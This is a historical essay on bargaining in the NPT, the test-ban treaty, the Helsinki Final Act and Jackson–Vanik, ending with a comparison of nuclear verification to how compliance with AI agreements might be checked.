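In the AI talks, governments have mostly addressed both safety and access to technology without trading one for the other. The negotiators of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) made that kind of trade in 1968. States without nuclear weapons renounced them and accepted inspections in return for promises of help with nuclear energy and negotiations on disarmament. The treaty is legally binding, has 191 parties and relies on international inspectors, so it has wider participation, greater legal force and stronger verification than any AI agreement. But its members have argued over the promises for most of its history, and their last three review conferences ended without an agreed text.

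### Commercial fears in West Germany and Italy

The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors compare a country's records of uranium and plutonium with what they find in its plants, to detect any diversion to weapons. In the 1960s West Germany, Italy and Japan were building civilian nuclear industries that would have to compete with American, British and French companies, which faced no such inspections.

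The West German debate was especially bitter. *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967) surveyed the objections for the US Secretary of State. Critics feared that West German companies would miss the commercial "spin-off" from weapons research. They also thought that inspectors from Communist countries might steal industrial secrets, or that Moscow might obstruct civilian projects by claiming they had a hidden military purpose. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, and Helmut Schmidt, who led the Social Democrats in parliament, supported the treaty in principle but wanted guarantees for industry. Western spokesmen replied that a country could reject any particular inspector. A West German reactor expert told ministers that missing the spin-off would do little harm, which reportedly reassured most of them.

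Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, attributed the opposition less to these commercial worries than to a fear that West Germany would always rank below Britain and France, and to suspicion that Washington had secretly made a deal with Moscow. Some conservatives also wanted to keep open the possibility of a European nuclear force. If Hughes was right, relative power and status mattered more than reactor sales, although politicians found it easier to complain publicly about industrial espionage.

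Italy had similar concerns. In a September 1967 meeting, the senior Italian diplomat Roberto Gaja said he feared that France would escape all controls and attract nuclear investment that would otherwise go to its neighbours, according to a formerly secret official history of the negotiations (U.S. Department of State, 2018). His American counterpart doubted that investment would move to France. Gaja also said that Italy's constitution prohibited treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. Italy had at first suggested concluding the treaty without its article on safeguards, according to the Rome research institute IAI, but nobody took up the idea.

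### Euratom and the wording on inspections

West Germany, Italy, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg already had a common inspection system under Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Euratom legally owned the civilian nuclear material in these countries. Its five non-nuclear members wanted the IAEA to verify Euratom's own checks, so that their plants would not face two full sets of inspections. The Soviet Union dismissed Euratom's system as self-inspection and wanted the IAEA to apply a single system everywhere.

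France made the problem harder because it did not intend to sign the treaty, and its foreign minister insisted that Euratom could not negotiate with the IAEA without French participation. The West Germans warned that Euratom might break up under the strain, which would free France from controls altogether.

On 1 September 1967 the Soviet delegation offered a compromise that let states make agreements with the IAEA "individually or together with other States". Euratom's five non-nuclear members could read this as permission to negotiate through Euratom, although the draft did not name it. Britain's ambassador to NATO thought the ambiguity was useful because Moscow might tolerate an interpretation it could never accept in writing. West Germany and Italy still objected, and Japan complained that its industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules.

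The United States answered on 2 November with a draft under which each state would accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded with" the IAEA. The Soviet negotiator called this evasive because it did not say that the safeguards would be the agency's own. The final treaty nonetheless includes both the American wording and the Soviet phrase about negotiating together with other states. It also requires inspections to avoid hampering economic or technological development.

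American officials had pointed out that the Euratom countries could sign and then withhold ratification if the talks with the IAEA went badly. The five waited until after Euratom and the IAEA concluded an agreement in 1973, and ratified the treaty together in May 1975. Their condition meets the strictest test for a real one, because the governments held out until others met it and then joined. Waiting also meant that they became full members five years after the treaty took effect.

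### The American and British offers

The Soviet Union refused to accept any inspections at home, which left the complaint about unequal treatment unresolved. At a NATO meeting in September 1967, Canada said it was prepared to reconsider its objections if the United States and Britain publicly accepted safeguards on their own peaceful nuclear activities. West Germany's ambassador to NATO also thought an Anglo-American offer made the inspections less discriminatory.

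On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Inspecting a civilian reactor in a country that already has the bomb does little to prevent proliferation. The offers served a commercial purpose, since American and British companies would risk the same delays and loss of secrets as their West German competitors. They placed little burden on the two governments, and the IAEA, which has a limited budget, has inspected only a small number of the plants offered.

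For similar reasons, the treaty later seemed less threatening to West German industry. According to a West German assessment in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Japan, Sweden, Canada and Italy would probably ratify. These countries had the most advanced civilian industries after West Germany's. If its main rivals among the non-nuclear states also accepted inspections, West Germany would gain less by staying out.

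### Nuclear energy and disarmament

In Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties recognise an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The link between peaceful nuclear energy and weapons control was substantive, since the same uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. Inspections were supposed to let countries share nuclear technology without spreading weapons.

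Article VI commits each party to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such article in the identical drafts they presented in August 1967. They added it after Mexico and other non-nuclear states pressed them, but refused to name specific measures or a date. The nuclear powers could therefore argue indefinitely about whether they were negotiating seriously enough, while non-nuclear signatories had to accept inspections within a fixed period.

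### How West Germany came to sign

These concessions did not settle the argument in Bonn, where Christian Democrats, their Bavarian allies and Social Democrats governed together. Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister and leader of the Bavarian party, complained of a treaty "imposed on us" (*Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*, 1967) and insisted that West Germany could not join while he remained in the cabinet. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* recounts that in 1968 he told party colleagues he would break up their joint parliamentary group with the Christian Democrats if the government prepared to sign. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger postponed the decision until after the next election.

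Brandt won power in September 1969 with the support of the liberals, and his government signed the treaty two months later. It attached a statement that it expected other countries to re-examine restrictions on the flow of scientific information, according to IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020). Strauß was clearly a domestic veto player, since his refusal is on record and the policy changed once he left office. But an American diplomat had reported in 1967 that none of the top 50 or 60 West German politicians and officials supported the treaty. Most expected to have to join anyway, because their allies and the Soviet Union wanted them to. West Germany's dependence on other powers probably made it likely to sign, and domestic politics determined the timing.

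### The Middle East and the extension of the treaty

Italy also disliked a permanent treaty and proposed a time limit. In a talking paper published by the National Security Archive, American officials answered that a limit would tempt some members to prepare to build weapons when the treaty ended. The negotiators compromised by requiring a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The requirement gave non-nuclear states new leverage when the conference met in New York in 1995.

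The nuclear powers wanted to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Egypt and other Arab states objected to permanently renouncing nuclear weapons while Israel, which has them but has never confirmed it, remained outside the treaty. The United States, Britain and Russia therefore sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and urging every country in the region to join the treaty. The conference adopted both the resolution and the indefinite extension without a vote.

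The resolution may not have been needed to secure the extension, since more than 100 states had already sponsored a proposal to make the treaty permanent. But it allowed the conference to avoid a divisive vote that would have left a bitter minority inside the treaty. Arab governments regarded the resolution as part of what they received in return for accepting the extension. Egypt's representative said in 2015 that it had "underpinned" the indefinite extension (United Nations, *Consensus Eludes Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference as Positions Harden*, 2015).

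The extension took effect at once, but the promised zone required the cooperation of Israel, which had not signed the non-proliferation treaty. In 2010 the members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it never took place. The draft final document of 2015 would have had the UN Secretary-General convene one by March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft. The United States insisted that the initiative come from all the countries in the region, and Canada objected to imposing an outcome on Israel.

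These conferences can vote in principle, but by custom they adopt final documents by consensus. When three governments refused, they therefore blocked the whole 184-paragraph text, including the parts unrelated to their objection. Russia, China and the Arab group were prepared to accept it despite their reservations. Speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, Iran accused the American and British governments of wasting the opportunity in order to protect "a single non-signatory". The American position had strategic and domestic support, because Israel was a close ally and had many supporters in Congress.

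Egypt and its allies then took the proposal for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction to the General Assembly, where they could win a vote. The UN has held regular conferences on the zone since 2019, but Israel and the United States have stayed away.

### The 2026 Review Conference

War in the Middle East also overshadowed the conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026, and had bombed nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. The final draft contained a paragraph, still in brackets, that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on this language. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the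 attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft forward because he knew it would not win consensus.

Each side made its consent depend on one passage about a regional conflict. But Iran's compliance is part of the treaty's subject, so the American demand was more relevant to the negotiations than Russia's complaint about observers was to the weapons talks in Geneva. Viet also removed paragraphs on North Korea and on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, apparently because Russia objected. The removals upset Japan, South Korea and several European states. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over the Zaporizhzhia plant.

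Goodman concluded in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that review conferences cannot ignore regional issues but should not focus on them. The 1985 conference is a precedent for this restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union helped it reach consensus, although Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq four years earlier (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026).

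Wan (2026) argued in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that the dispute over Iran concealed the weakness of the draft. It shrank from 13 pages to eight. The five nuclear powers, which disagreed about almost everything else, had together removed specific commitments on disarmament. Successive drafts dropped passages on the urgency of disarmament and on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which had expired in February. They also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), although the American and Chinese presidents had both affirmed that principle in 2024.

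On the last day, the United States tried to save the paragraphs on improving the review process by having them adopted separately. Japan agreed, but China objected to taking one part out of a package, and Russia and Iran also refused. The members had linked the subjects to balance their interests, so they could not keep a part that seems to have been less controversial. The treaty remains in force, and the next conference is due in 2031.

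### India and the test ban

At the 1995 conference the nuclear powers had also promised to complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996. Governments were already negotiating it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. India had called for an end to testing as early as 1954, under Jawaharlal Nehru, and in 1993 it had co-sponsored a UN resolution for a ban with the United States. By early 1996 it wanted the treaty to also commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons within a fixed period.

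India argued that a test ban without a timetable for disarmament would preserve an unequal situation. The five nuclear powers had carried out about 2,000 tests and could keep improving their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments, while India had exploded a single device, in 1974. The permanent extension of the NPT, which India had never joined, strengthened its belief that the five intended to keep their weapons for good.

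India also had security reasons to refuse the test ban treaty. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and was still testing nuclear weapons in July 1996, and Pakistan had developed a nuclear capability with Chinese help. In June 1996, Ambassador Arundhati Ghose told the conference that India could not sign the draft, citing national security as well as disarmament. The five nuclear powers were certain to reject the timetable for disarmament that India demanded, so critics suspected that India had deliberately chosen a condition that nobody would meet. The Indian government had prepared a nuclear test in late 1995 but called it off after American satellites detected the preparations.

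Domestic opinion also made it difficult for India to sign the test ban treaty. The main parties and most newspapers opposed it, and nuclear scientists wanted to keep the option of further tests. India kept the same position under three prime ministers from different parties in the spring of 1996, so a purely partisan explanation is unlikely. Public opinion is harder to separate from regional rivalry, since voters and politicians were worried about the same neighbours as the generals. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, which had campaigned for nuclear weapons, ordered tests in May 1998, two months after it returned to power. Pakistan tested its own weapons the same month.

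In August 1996 India blocked the adoption of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with only Bhutan and Libya joining India in voting against it. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty used the same route in 2013.

### The 44 states and the US Senate

The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty over India's objection, but the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a rule that would include India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. India saw the rule as an attempt to coerce it, which hardened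 its opposition.

This clause gave each of the 44 states a veto, and nine ratifications are now missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Several of these states are waiting for a rival to ratify first, so one state's refusal helps another justify its own.

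President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the test ban treaty, in September 1996, but he needed 67 votes in the Senate to ratify it. To win over the weapons laboratories and their supporters, he promised a programme to maintain the arsenal without test explosions, a side payment worth billions of dollars a year. But Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until Clinton submitted the Kyoto climate agreement and changes to a missile defence treaty. Helms disliked both and expected to defeat them, so this was tactical linkage by a legislator against his own president.

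In the autumn of 1999 Democrats demanded action on the test ban treaty, and Republican leaders unexpectedly offered a quick vote. When it became clear that the treaty would lose, 62 senators asked for a postponement, but a few Republicans refused. On 13 October the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests and that American weapons would remain reliable without testing. Relations between the parties were also poor after Clinton's impeachment trial that year.

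Relative power would predict that the United States would ratify the test ban treaty, since it had carried out more tests than any other country and would have benefited from stopping its rivals. The Senate's vote is better evidence of a domestic veto than American negotiators' claims about Congress during the Council of Europe talks, because the senators actually rejected the text. But Clinton's successors did not ask for another vote, and American opposition has since hardened. Flatoff and Kimball reported that in 2026 the United States tried to delete support for the test ban from the NPT conference's draft, but most other governments resisted and the passage stayed in.

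The test ban treaty has some effect even though it is not in force. An international network of monitoring stations already operates, and since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon. The United States alleges that China carried out a prohibited test in 2020, but no government can demand an on-site inspection to settle the question until the treaty is in force.

### Why promises led to later disputes

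In the nuclear treaties, the timing of a concession affected whether it caused trouble later.

| Demand | What states received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A role for Euratom in inspections | Flexible wording, then an agreement with the IAEA | Settled before the five states ratified in 1975 |
| Inspections of American and British civilian plants | Voluntary offers in 1967 | Kept, but on a small scale |
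| Access to nuclear technology | Article IV | Disputes over export controls and enrichment |
| Nuclear disarmament | Article VI, without a date | Large cuts after the Cold War, but no limits in force since February 2026 |
| A Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | A resolution in 1995 | No zone |
| An end to testing | A promise in 1995 to finish a treaty by 1996 | Treaty adopted on time, but not in force |

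The Euratom countries obtained what they wanted before they ratified, while most other non-nuclear states accepted a promise of future action and gave up their main leverage when they joined. A vague promise is often easier to agree on because each government can describe it differently to its own public. States then argue about what it means later, when they can protest only by blocking a conference or by leaving a treaty that still protects them from their neighbours.

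Members disagree about whether the nuclear powers have broken Article VI. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the weapons they had in the 1980s, and they can fairly say that the article sets no deadline. Non-nuclear states reply that all five powers are now modernising or expanding their arsenals. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* warned that governments increasingly treat the linked obligations as separate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers in 2026 that they were wrong to expect other states to meet their obligations regardless.

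Nearly all non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have so far kept their commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, in 2003, and Chatham House noted that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. The nuclear powers' unfulfilled promises have damaged the treaty's review conferences much more than the basic ban on acquiring weapons. Most members also have their own reasons to avoid a regional arms race, so their compliance does not prove that the treaty's exchange of commitments works well.

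Article IV has caused a different dispute, over access to peaceful nuclear technology. India made its 1974 nuclear explosive with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by restricting sales of sensitive equipment, and many developing countries complained that this broke the article's promise of access. Iran has cited Article IV to defend its uranium enrichment.

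### Nuclear material and AI models

Several developing countries have suggested at the United Nations that they receive access to AI in return for accepting safety rules. A government that wants this exchange might see the NPT as a model. The comparison helps explain the politics of such an exchange, but it is much less useful for understanding verification.

Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, seal containers and put cameras in storage rooms. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, may be enough for a bomb, so it knows roughly how much missing material would matter. Making either material requires specialised plants, and any given kilogram can be in only one country at a time.

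An AI model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and the software to run it. Anyone who obtains the file can easily copy it and send it abroad without anything going missing from the original owner's inventory. A developer cannot recall weights it has published. A model's danger is also harder to measure, because users can give it new tools or train it further after an inspector has tested it. An enrichment limit can separate ordinary reactor fuel from bomb material, but the biological knowledge that makes a model useful to a hospital may also help someone make a weapon.

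Advanced chips are a closer equivalent to nuclear material. Few companies can make them, officials can count them, and large data centres use enough electricity to be noticed. A treaty could therefore offer chips to countries that accept inspections. But inspectors cannot tell from a chip count what a company is training, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. Customers can also rent computing power in another country, which the United States tried to restrict in November 2026.

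AI inspections would raise a stronger fear of industrial espionage than nuclear inspections did in West Germany. An IAEA inspector can often verify a quantity of uranium without learning how the plant works, but someone who examines a frontier model closely may gain access to its weights or training methods, which are its owner's most valuable secrets. Most owners are private companies, so a government would have to give inspectors legal access to property that it does not control.

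Unlike an exporter of nuclear reactors, an AI company can keep its model on its own servers, sell access over the internet and cut off a customer that breaks the rules. Governments could therefore deliver access and safety commitments in small steps, without relying on a distant promise like Article VI. But a country that depends on such a service can lose it for unrelated political reasons, and foreign users briefly lost access to the leading American models in June 2026. Governments worried about this may ask for chips or downloadable models, which would be much harder for a supplier to take back.

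## The Helsinki conference and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

In the early 1970s the Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders and better access to American trade. Western governments and the US Congress each tried to use one of these wishes to win more freedom for Soviet citizens. At the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), Western diplomats asked that the text confirming the borders also provide for easier contact between people in East and West. Congress made normal trade terms depend on freedom to emigrate. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, rejected the American terms in January 1975 and signed the European text in August.

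### Borders and human contacts in one text

The conference opened in Helsinki in July 1973, moved to Geneva for almost two years, and ended in Helsinki on 1 August 1975, according to the Helsinki Commission's *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975). The 35 participants were the United States, Canada and nearly every European state. They worked by consensus and sorted their proposals into groups that diplomats called baskets:

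- The first covered security, including ten principles for relations between states and advance notice of large military manoeuvres.
- The second covered trade, science, technology and the environment.
- The third covered human contacts, information, culture and education.

A short final part provided for later meetings to review what governments had done.

No peace treaty had settled Germany's borders after the Second World War, and the Soviet Union had been asking for a European conference since the 1950s. It wanted the other states to accept the borders as permanent, and Brezhnev wanted their leaders to do so in person at a summit. Western European governments wanted families divided by the Cold War to be able to reunite, and journalists and newspapers to cross borders more easily. West Germany's constitution committed it to national unity, so it could not sign a text that ruled out a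 peaceful change of borders.

In the Final Act, the participants call one another's frontiers "inviolable", but a separate principle allows states to change them peacefully and by agreement. The provisions on human rights are balanced in a similar way. The Soviet Union wanted protection against interference, so the text includes non-intervention in internal affairs and each state's right to determine its own laws. But the participants also promise to respect human rights and to take account of the Final Act when they make laws. They must apply all ten principles equally, so no government could officially accept the principle on frontiers and ignore the others.

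The third basket contains more practical commitments. Governments agreed to treat applications for family reunification "in a positive and humanitarian spirit", to lower fees gradually, and to make it easier for journalists to get visas. None of this was legally binding, and governments faced no penalty for failing to act.

Western governments made the closing summit that Brezhnev wanted depend on progress in the third basket. In December 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the American and French presidents were ready to finish the long discussion of that basket and close the conference with a summit. In return they expected "at least a small gesture towards the position of the West", as Dobrynin (1974) recorded in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*. The two presidents cared less about the wording on borders and would accept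 whatever Moscow and Bonn could agree on. Kissinger stated the condition in private and named no figure or deadline.

### How Malta held up the conference

Malta had about 300,000 people, but the consensus rule gave it as much power as the Soviet Union to stop the conference. Its prime minister, Dom Mintoff, argued that Europe could not be secure unless the Mediterranean was. American and Soviet fleets faced each other there, and Arab states and Israel had gone to war in October 1973. Yugoslavia made the same argument with Austria's support, but most participants were unconvinced, as *Mediterranean European Security* recounts.

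By July 1975 the other governments had agreed to continue contacts on Mediterranean security after the conference. Mintoff then demanded one more phrase, making "reduction of armed forces in the region" a purpose of those contacts. He withheld his consent from a package that included the date of the closing summit, so the leaders could not plan their travel until he was satisfied.

According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, on 11 July West Germany supported what it described as firm French opposition, and thought it could persuade Mintoff to withdraw. By the next afternoon the French were softening, because Arab governments were praising Mintoff and France did not want to offend them. The West Germans then decided not to use up their influence on him. At Heathrow, Kissinger told the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, that it was "ridiculous to hold up the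 Conference on that paragraph". Callaghan thought the paragraph meant nothing. That evening the NATO delegations accepted Malta's wording unchanged.

Malta believed that European and Mediterranean security were connected, so in that sense the linkage was substantive. But its leverage came from the summit date, which had nothing to do with naval forces. Mintoff won because the phrase was a minor concession for the other states, and a delay would have been a serious setback. For the same reason, he got only the phrase, and the American and Soviet fleets stayed where they were.

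He used the method again at the follow-up meetings. An article in MaltaToday (2009) counted four times he denied consensus between 1973 and 1983, the last of which delayed the end of the Madrid meeting by 53 days. The article, by a critic of Mintoff's tactics, disputed the popular belief that Malta got what it wanted, and recalled that the other states had threatened to exclude Malta. Malta had asked for a conference on security, but in Madrid the other states conceded a seminar on economic and cultural cooperation.

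### Kissinger's linkage and Jackson's

Kissinger himself supported linkage. When he and President Richard Nixon took office in 1969, they wanted progress on arms control and trade to depend on Soviet restraint elsewhere, especially in Vietnam and the Middle East. Kissinger later described the aim as "the maximum degree of links between the two countries", which would give Moscow more to lose from a crisis. He wanted the president to decide when to offer or withhold a benefit, and he applied the policy to Soviet conduct abroad.

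In October 1972 Nixon's administration signed a trade agreement promising the Soviet Union most-favoured-nation treatment, meaning the tariffs that the United States charged most countries. Only Congress could grant this. Two months earlier the Soviet government had introduced a "diploma tax", which required emigrants to repay the cost of their higher education. The tax could exceed ten years' salary and fell mainly on Jews who wanted to move to Israel.

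Two Democrats, Senator Henry Jackson of Washington State and Representative Charles Vanik of Ohio, proposed denying normal tariffs and government credits to Communist countries that restricted emigration. Jackson distrusted détente, Nixon's policy of reducing tensions with Moscow, and wanted to be president. He brought together groups that agreed on little else. Jewish organisations wanted to help emigrants, trade unions disliked both Communism and cheap imports, conservatives thought détente was too generous, and many liberals cared about human rights. More than 70 senators sponsored the proposal, and in December 1973 the House of Representatives approved it by 319 votes to 80.

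Congress was therefore a domestic veto player with a clear demand, and Kissinger had to bargain with Jackson as well as with Moscow. Nixon could choose whether to link Okinawa to textiles, but his successor, Gerald Ford, could not remove the emigration condition from the trade bill.

In testimony to the Senate Finance Committee on 3 December 1974, printed in *The Department of State Bulletin* (1974), Kissinger explained his objections. He said emigration had risen from 400 people in 1968 to about 33,500 in 1973, partly because American officials had raised the subject privately while relations were improving. He said Moscow regarded emigration as an internal matter and would repudiate any claim that it had made a formal agreement. He also thought that no powerful state would tolerate "constant and demonstrative efforts to picture it as yielding", and that the people who wanted to leave would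 suffer as a result.

A Soviet record supports part of each man's argument. The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration* describes a transcript from March 1973 in which Brezhnev discussed the diploma tax with the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee. He cited Jackson's amendment as a reason to let people emigrate, so the public threat mattered as well as Kissinger's quiet requests. But Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, and others objected that repealing the tax would look like a concession to the Americans. The leaders kept the law but stopped enforcing it, which let them satisfy Washington without admitting it.

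### Why Moscow rejected the trade agreement

In 1974 Kissinger collected explanations of Soviet emigration practice from Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and passed them to Jackson and two other senators. On 18 October Jackson published an exchange of letters with Kissinger. Kissinger's letter reported that applicants would not face punishment and that only people with security clearances would be refused. Jackson replied that he would treat 60,000 emigrants a year as the minimum sign of good faith. In return, the senators agreed to let the president waive the amendment for 18 months at first, and then for a year at a time.

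Soviet officials had never accepted a number. In *Message From the Counselor of the Department of State*, Kissinger's adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt described the quarrel that followed. On 21 October the White House announced that the Soviet assurances contained no specific figures. Jackson warned that a Soviet repudiation would "ruin the bill", and threatened to publish a list of 120,000 known applicants to prove that 60,000 was modest. Jackson had to show his supporters a measurable victory, while Kissinger had to assure Moscow that it had not conceded one.

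On 26 October Gromyko handed Kissinger a letter denying that his government had given any assurances. In his prepared testimony in December, Kissinger warned of such a denial but did not mention that he had already received one. The Soviet news agency TASS published the letter on 18 December, while Congress was still working on the bill, and the American news agency JTA reported it in *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*. Congress passed the bill anyway, and Ford signed it on 3 January 1975.

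A second law had meanwhile made the bargain less attractive by limiting new loans to the Soviet Union from the Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender, to $300 million over four years. JTA's *U.S. Says Detente Not Over* reported that Moscow had expected up to $8 billion. Dobrynin told Kissinger that $75 million a year was "next to nothing" for trade between two such large countries. By his account, Kissinger had not known how bad the terms were, shouted at an aide over the telephone, then called Ford to suggest threatening a veto. Dobrynin was reporting to his superiors and may have exaggerated the effect of his firmness, but his record suggests that money mattered as much as principle, at least in December.

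The Soviet government told Washington on 10 January that it would not put the 1972 trade agreement into force. It complained that the agreement had promised normal tariffs without conditions and that the new law interfered in its domestic affairs. Kissinger announced the rejection at a news conference, where he called the loan limit "undoubtedly an important factor" and also blamed the public statements that had followed the October letters (transcript, Ford Library). He thought Soviet leaders had weighed the gains from trade against the intrusion they would have to accept, and decided the gains were not worth it.

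More than 100 Soviet Jews signed a letter that blamed the loan limit, rather than the emigration clause, for the repudiation of the trade pact, according to JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due*. The signers had an interest in defending the amendment, but Kissinger's own remarks make their view plausible. Because the two laws passed within weeks, nobody can say whether Moscow would have accepted the emigration terms in return for several billion dollars in loans.

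The dispute did not spread to the European conference. On 9 January, the day before the rejection, Ford wrote to Brezhnev that the conference must succeed, and negotiations in Geneva continued. Both governments were able to continue with one linked bargain even though another had failed.

### Emigration before and after the amendment

*A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (Tolts, 2021) has the best series of emigration figures. The table sums Tolts's figures for the main destinations and includes non-Jewish relatives.

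| Year | Emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | |
| 1972 | 31,700 | Trade agreement; diploma tax |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Tax no longer enforced; House approves the amendment in December |
| 1974 | 20,600 | Kissinger and Jackson exchange letters |
| 1975 | 13,200 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement; Helsinki Final Act |
| 1977 | 16,800 | |
| 1979 | 51,400 | US–Soviet treaty on nuclear arms signed |
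| 1980 | 21,500 | Soviet troops in Afghanistan |
| 1984 | 900 | |
| 1987 | 8,200 | Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms |
| 1990 | 200,200 | Soviet economic crisis |

Kissinger later said that the open link between trade and emigration had "sharply reduced Soviet emigration", according to JTA's *Kissinger*. Emigration fell by more than 60 per cent between 1973 and 1975, but about two-thirds of that fall came in 1974, before Ford signed the law. Moscow may have been reacting to the House vote. The October 1973 war had also made moving to Israel more dangerous, and Kissinger told the Senate that he could only guess why the numbers had dropped.

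His other complaint is easier to support. After the Soviet Union refused the trade agreement, the United States had no tariff benefit to withdraw and could offer few loans unless the law changed. Western European countries and Japan supplied credit and technology instead. The United States even lost money, because the Soviet Union had made most of its wartime debt repayments conditional on receiving normal tariffs.

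Defenders of the amendment look at its effects over a longer period. The encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* notes that emigration soared whenever Moscow sought trade and other benefits from the United States, in 1978–79 and again in 1989–91. Under the amendment, Soviet leaders knew what they had to do to get those benefits. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a new trade agreement but refused to send it to Congress until the Soviet legislature passed a law on free emigration, which it did in May 1991. Romania had accepted the condition in 1975 and received normal tariffs, reviewed each year, until it gave them up in 1988.

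The long-run case also has a weakness. In 1979 Moscow wanted several things from Washington, including Senate approval of the arms treaty, and it allowed record emigration without receiving normal tariffs. Emigration fell in 1980 after the invasion of Afghanistan, although the trade law had not changed. Hundreds of thousands of people had already left by the time the Soviet emigration law passed in 1991, so the law confirmed a change that Gorbachev had made for wider reasons.

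The threat of losing trade seems to have helped emigration in 1973, when Soviet leaders still hoped to stop the amendment, and the prospect of gaining trade may have helped again at the end of the 1980s. The amendment is hardest to defend in the years between, when its condition stayed in force but the reward for meeting it looked small and uncertain. Supporters can fairly reply that emigration would have depended on the general state of US–Soviet relations anyway, and that quiet diplomacy had no means of protecting emigrants when relations were bad.

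### The effect of the Helsinki commitments

Many Americans thought the Soviet Union had won at Helsinki. Jackson opposed the Final Act, as did Ronald Reagan and groups representing Americans of Eastern European descent, who thought Ford was abandoning Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Ford had to declare that the United States still did not recognise the Soviet annexation of those countries. Brezhnev celebrated the recognition of Europe's borders, and Soviet newspapers printed the whole text of the Act.

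In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that this publicity later worked against Communist governments. They had accepted the human rights clauses to gain international legitimacy, expecting to ignore them at home. But the text confirms the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights, and dissidents took it literally. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded a group in Moscow to report violations of the Final Act. Charter 77 did similar work in Czechoslovakia from January 1977. Emigrants, journalists and a new commission in the US Congress carried their reports abroad, and Western diplomats raised individual cases at the review meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna.

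In Thomas's account, repression now damaged Soviet trade and diplomacy with the West. By the late 1980s, reformers around Gorbachev wanted to be accepted as part of Europe, and the Helsinki commitments were the standard they had to meet. When Moscow offered to host a CSCE conference on human rights, the United States and Britain made their consent conditional on better conduct, including the release of political prisoners. This was linkage again, but within a process the Soviet government had joined voluntarily.

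The most obvious objection is that the Soviet state suppressed the dissidents. Soviet police arrested Orlov in 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. The Moscow group dissolved in 1982, when most of its members were in prison or exile. Soviet activists had also been reporting abuses since the 1960s, so they did not need the Final Act to begin. In Poland, food prices, strikes and the Catholic Church did more to create a mass opposition than any diplomatic text.

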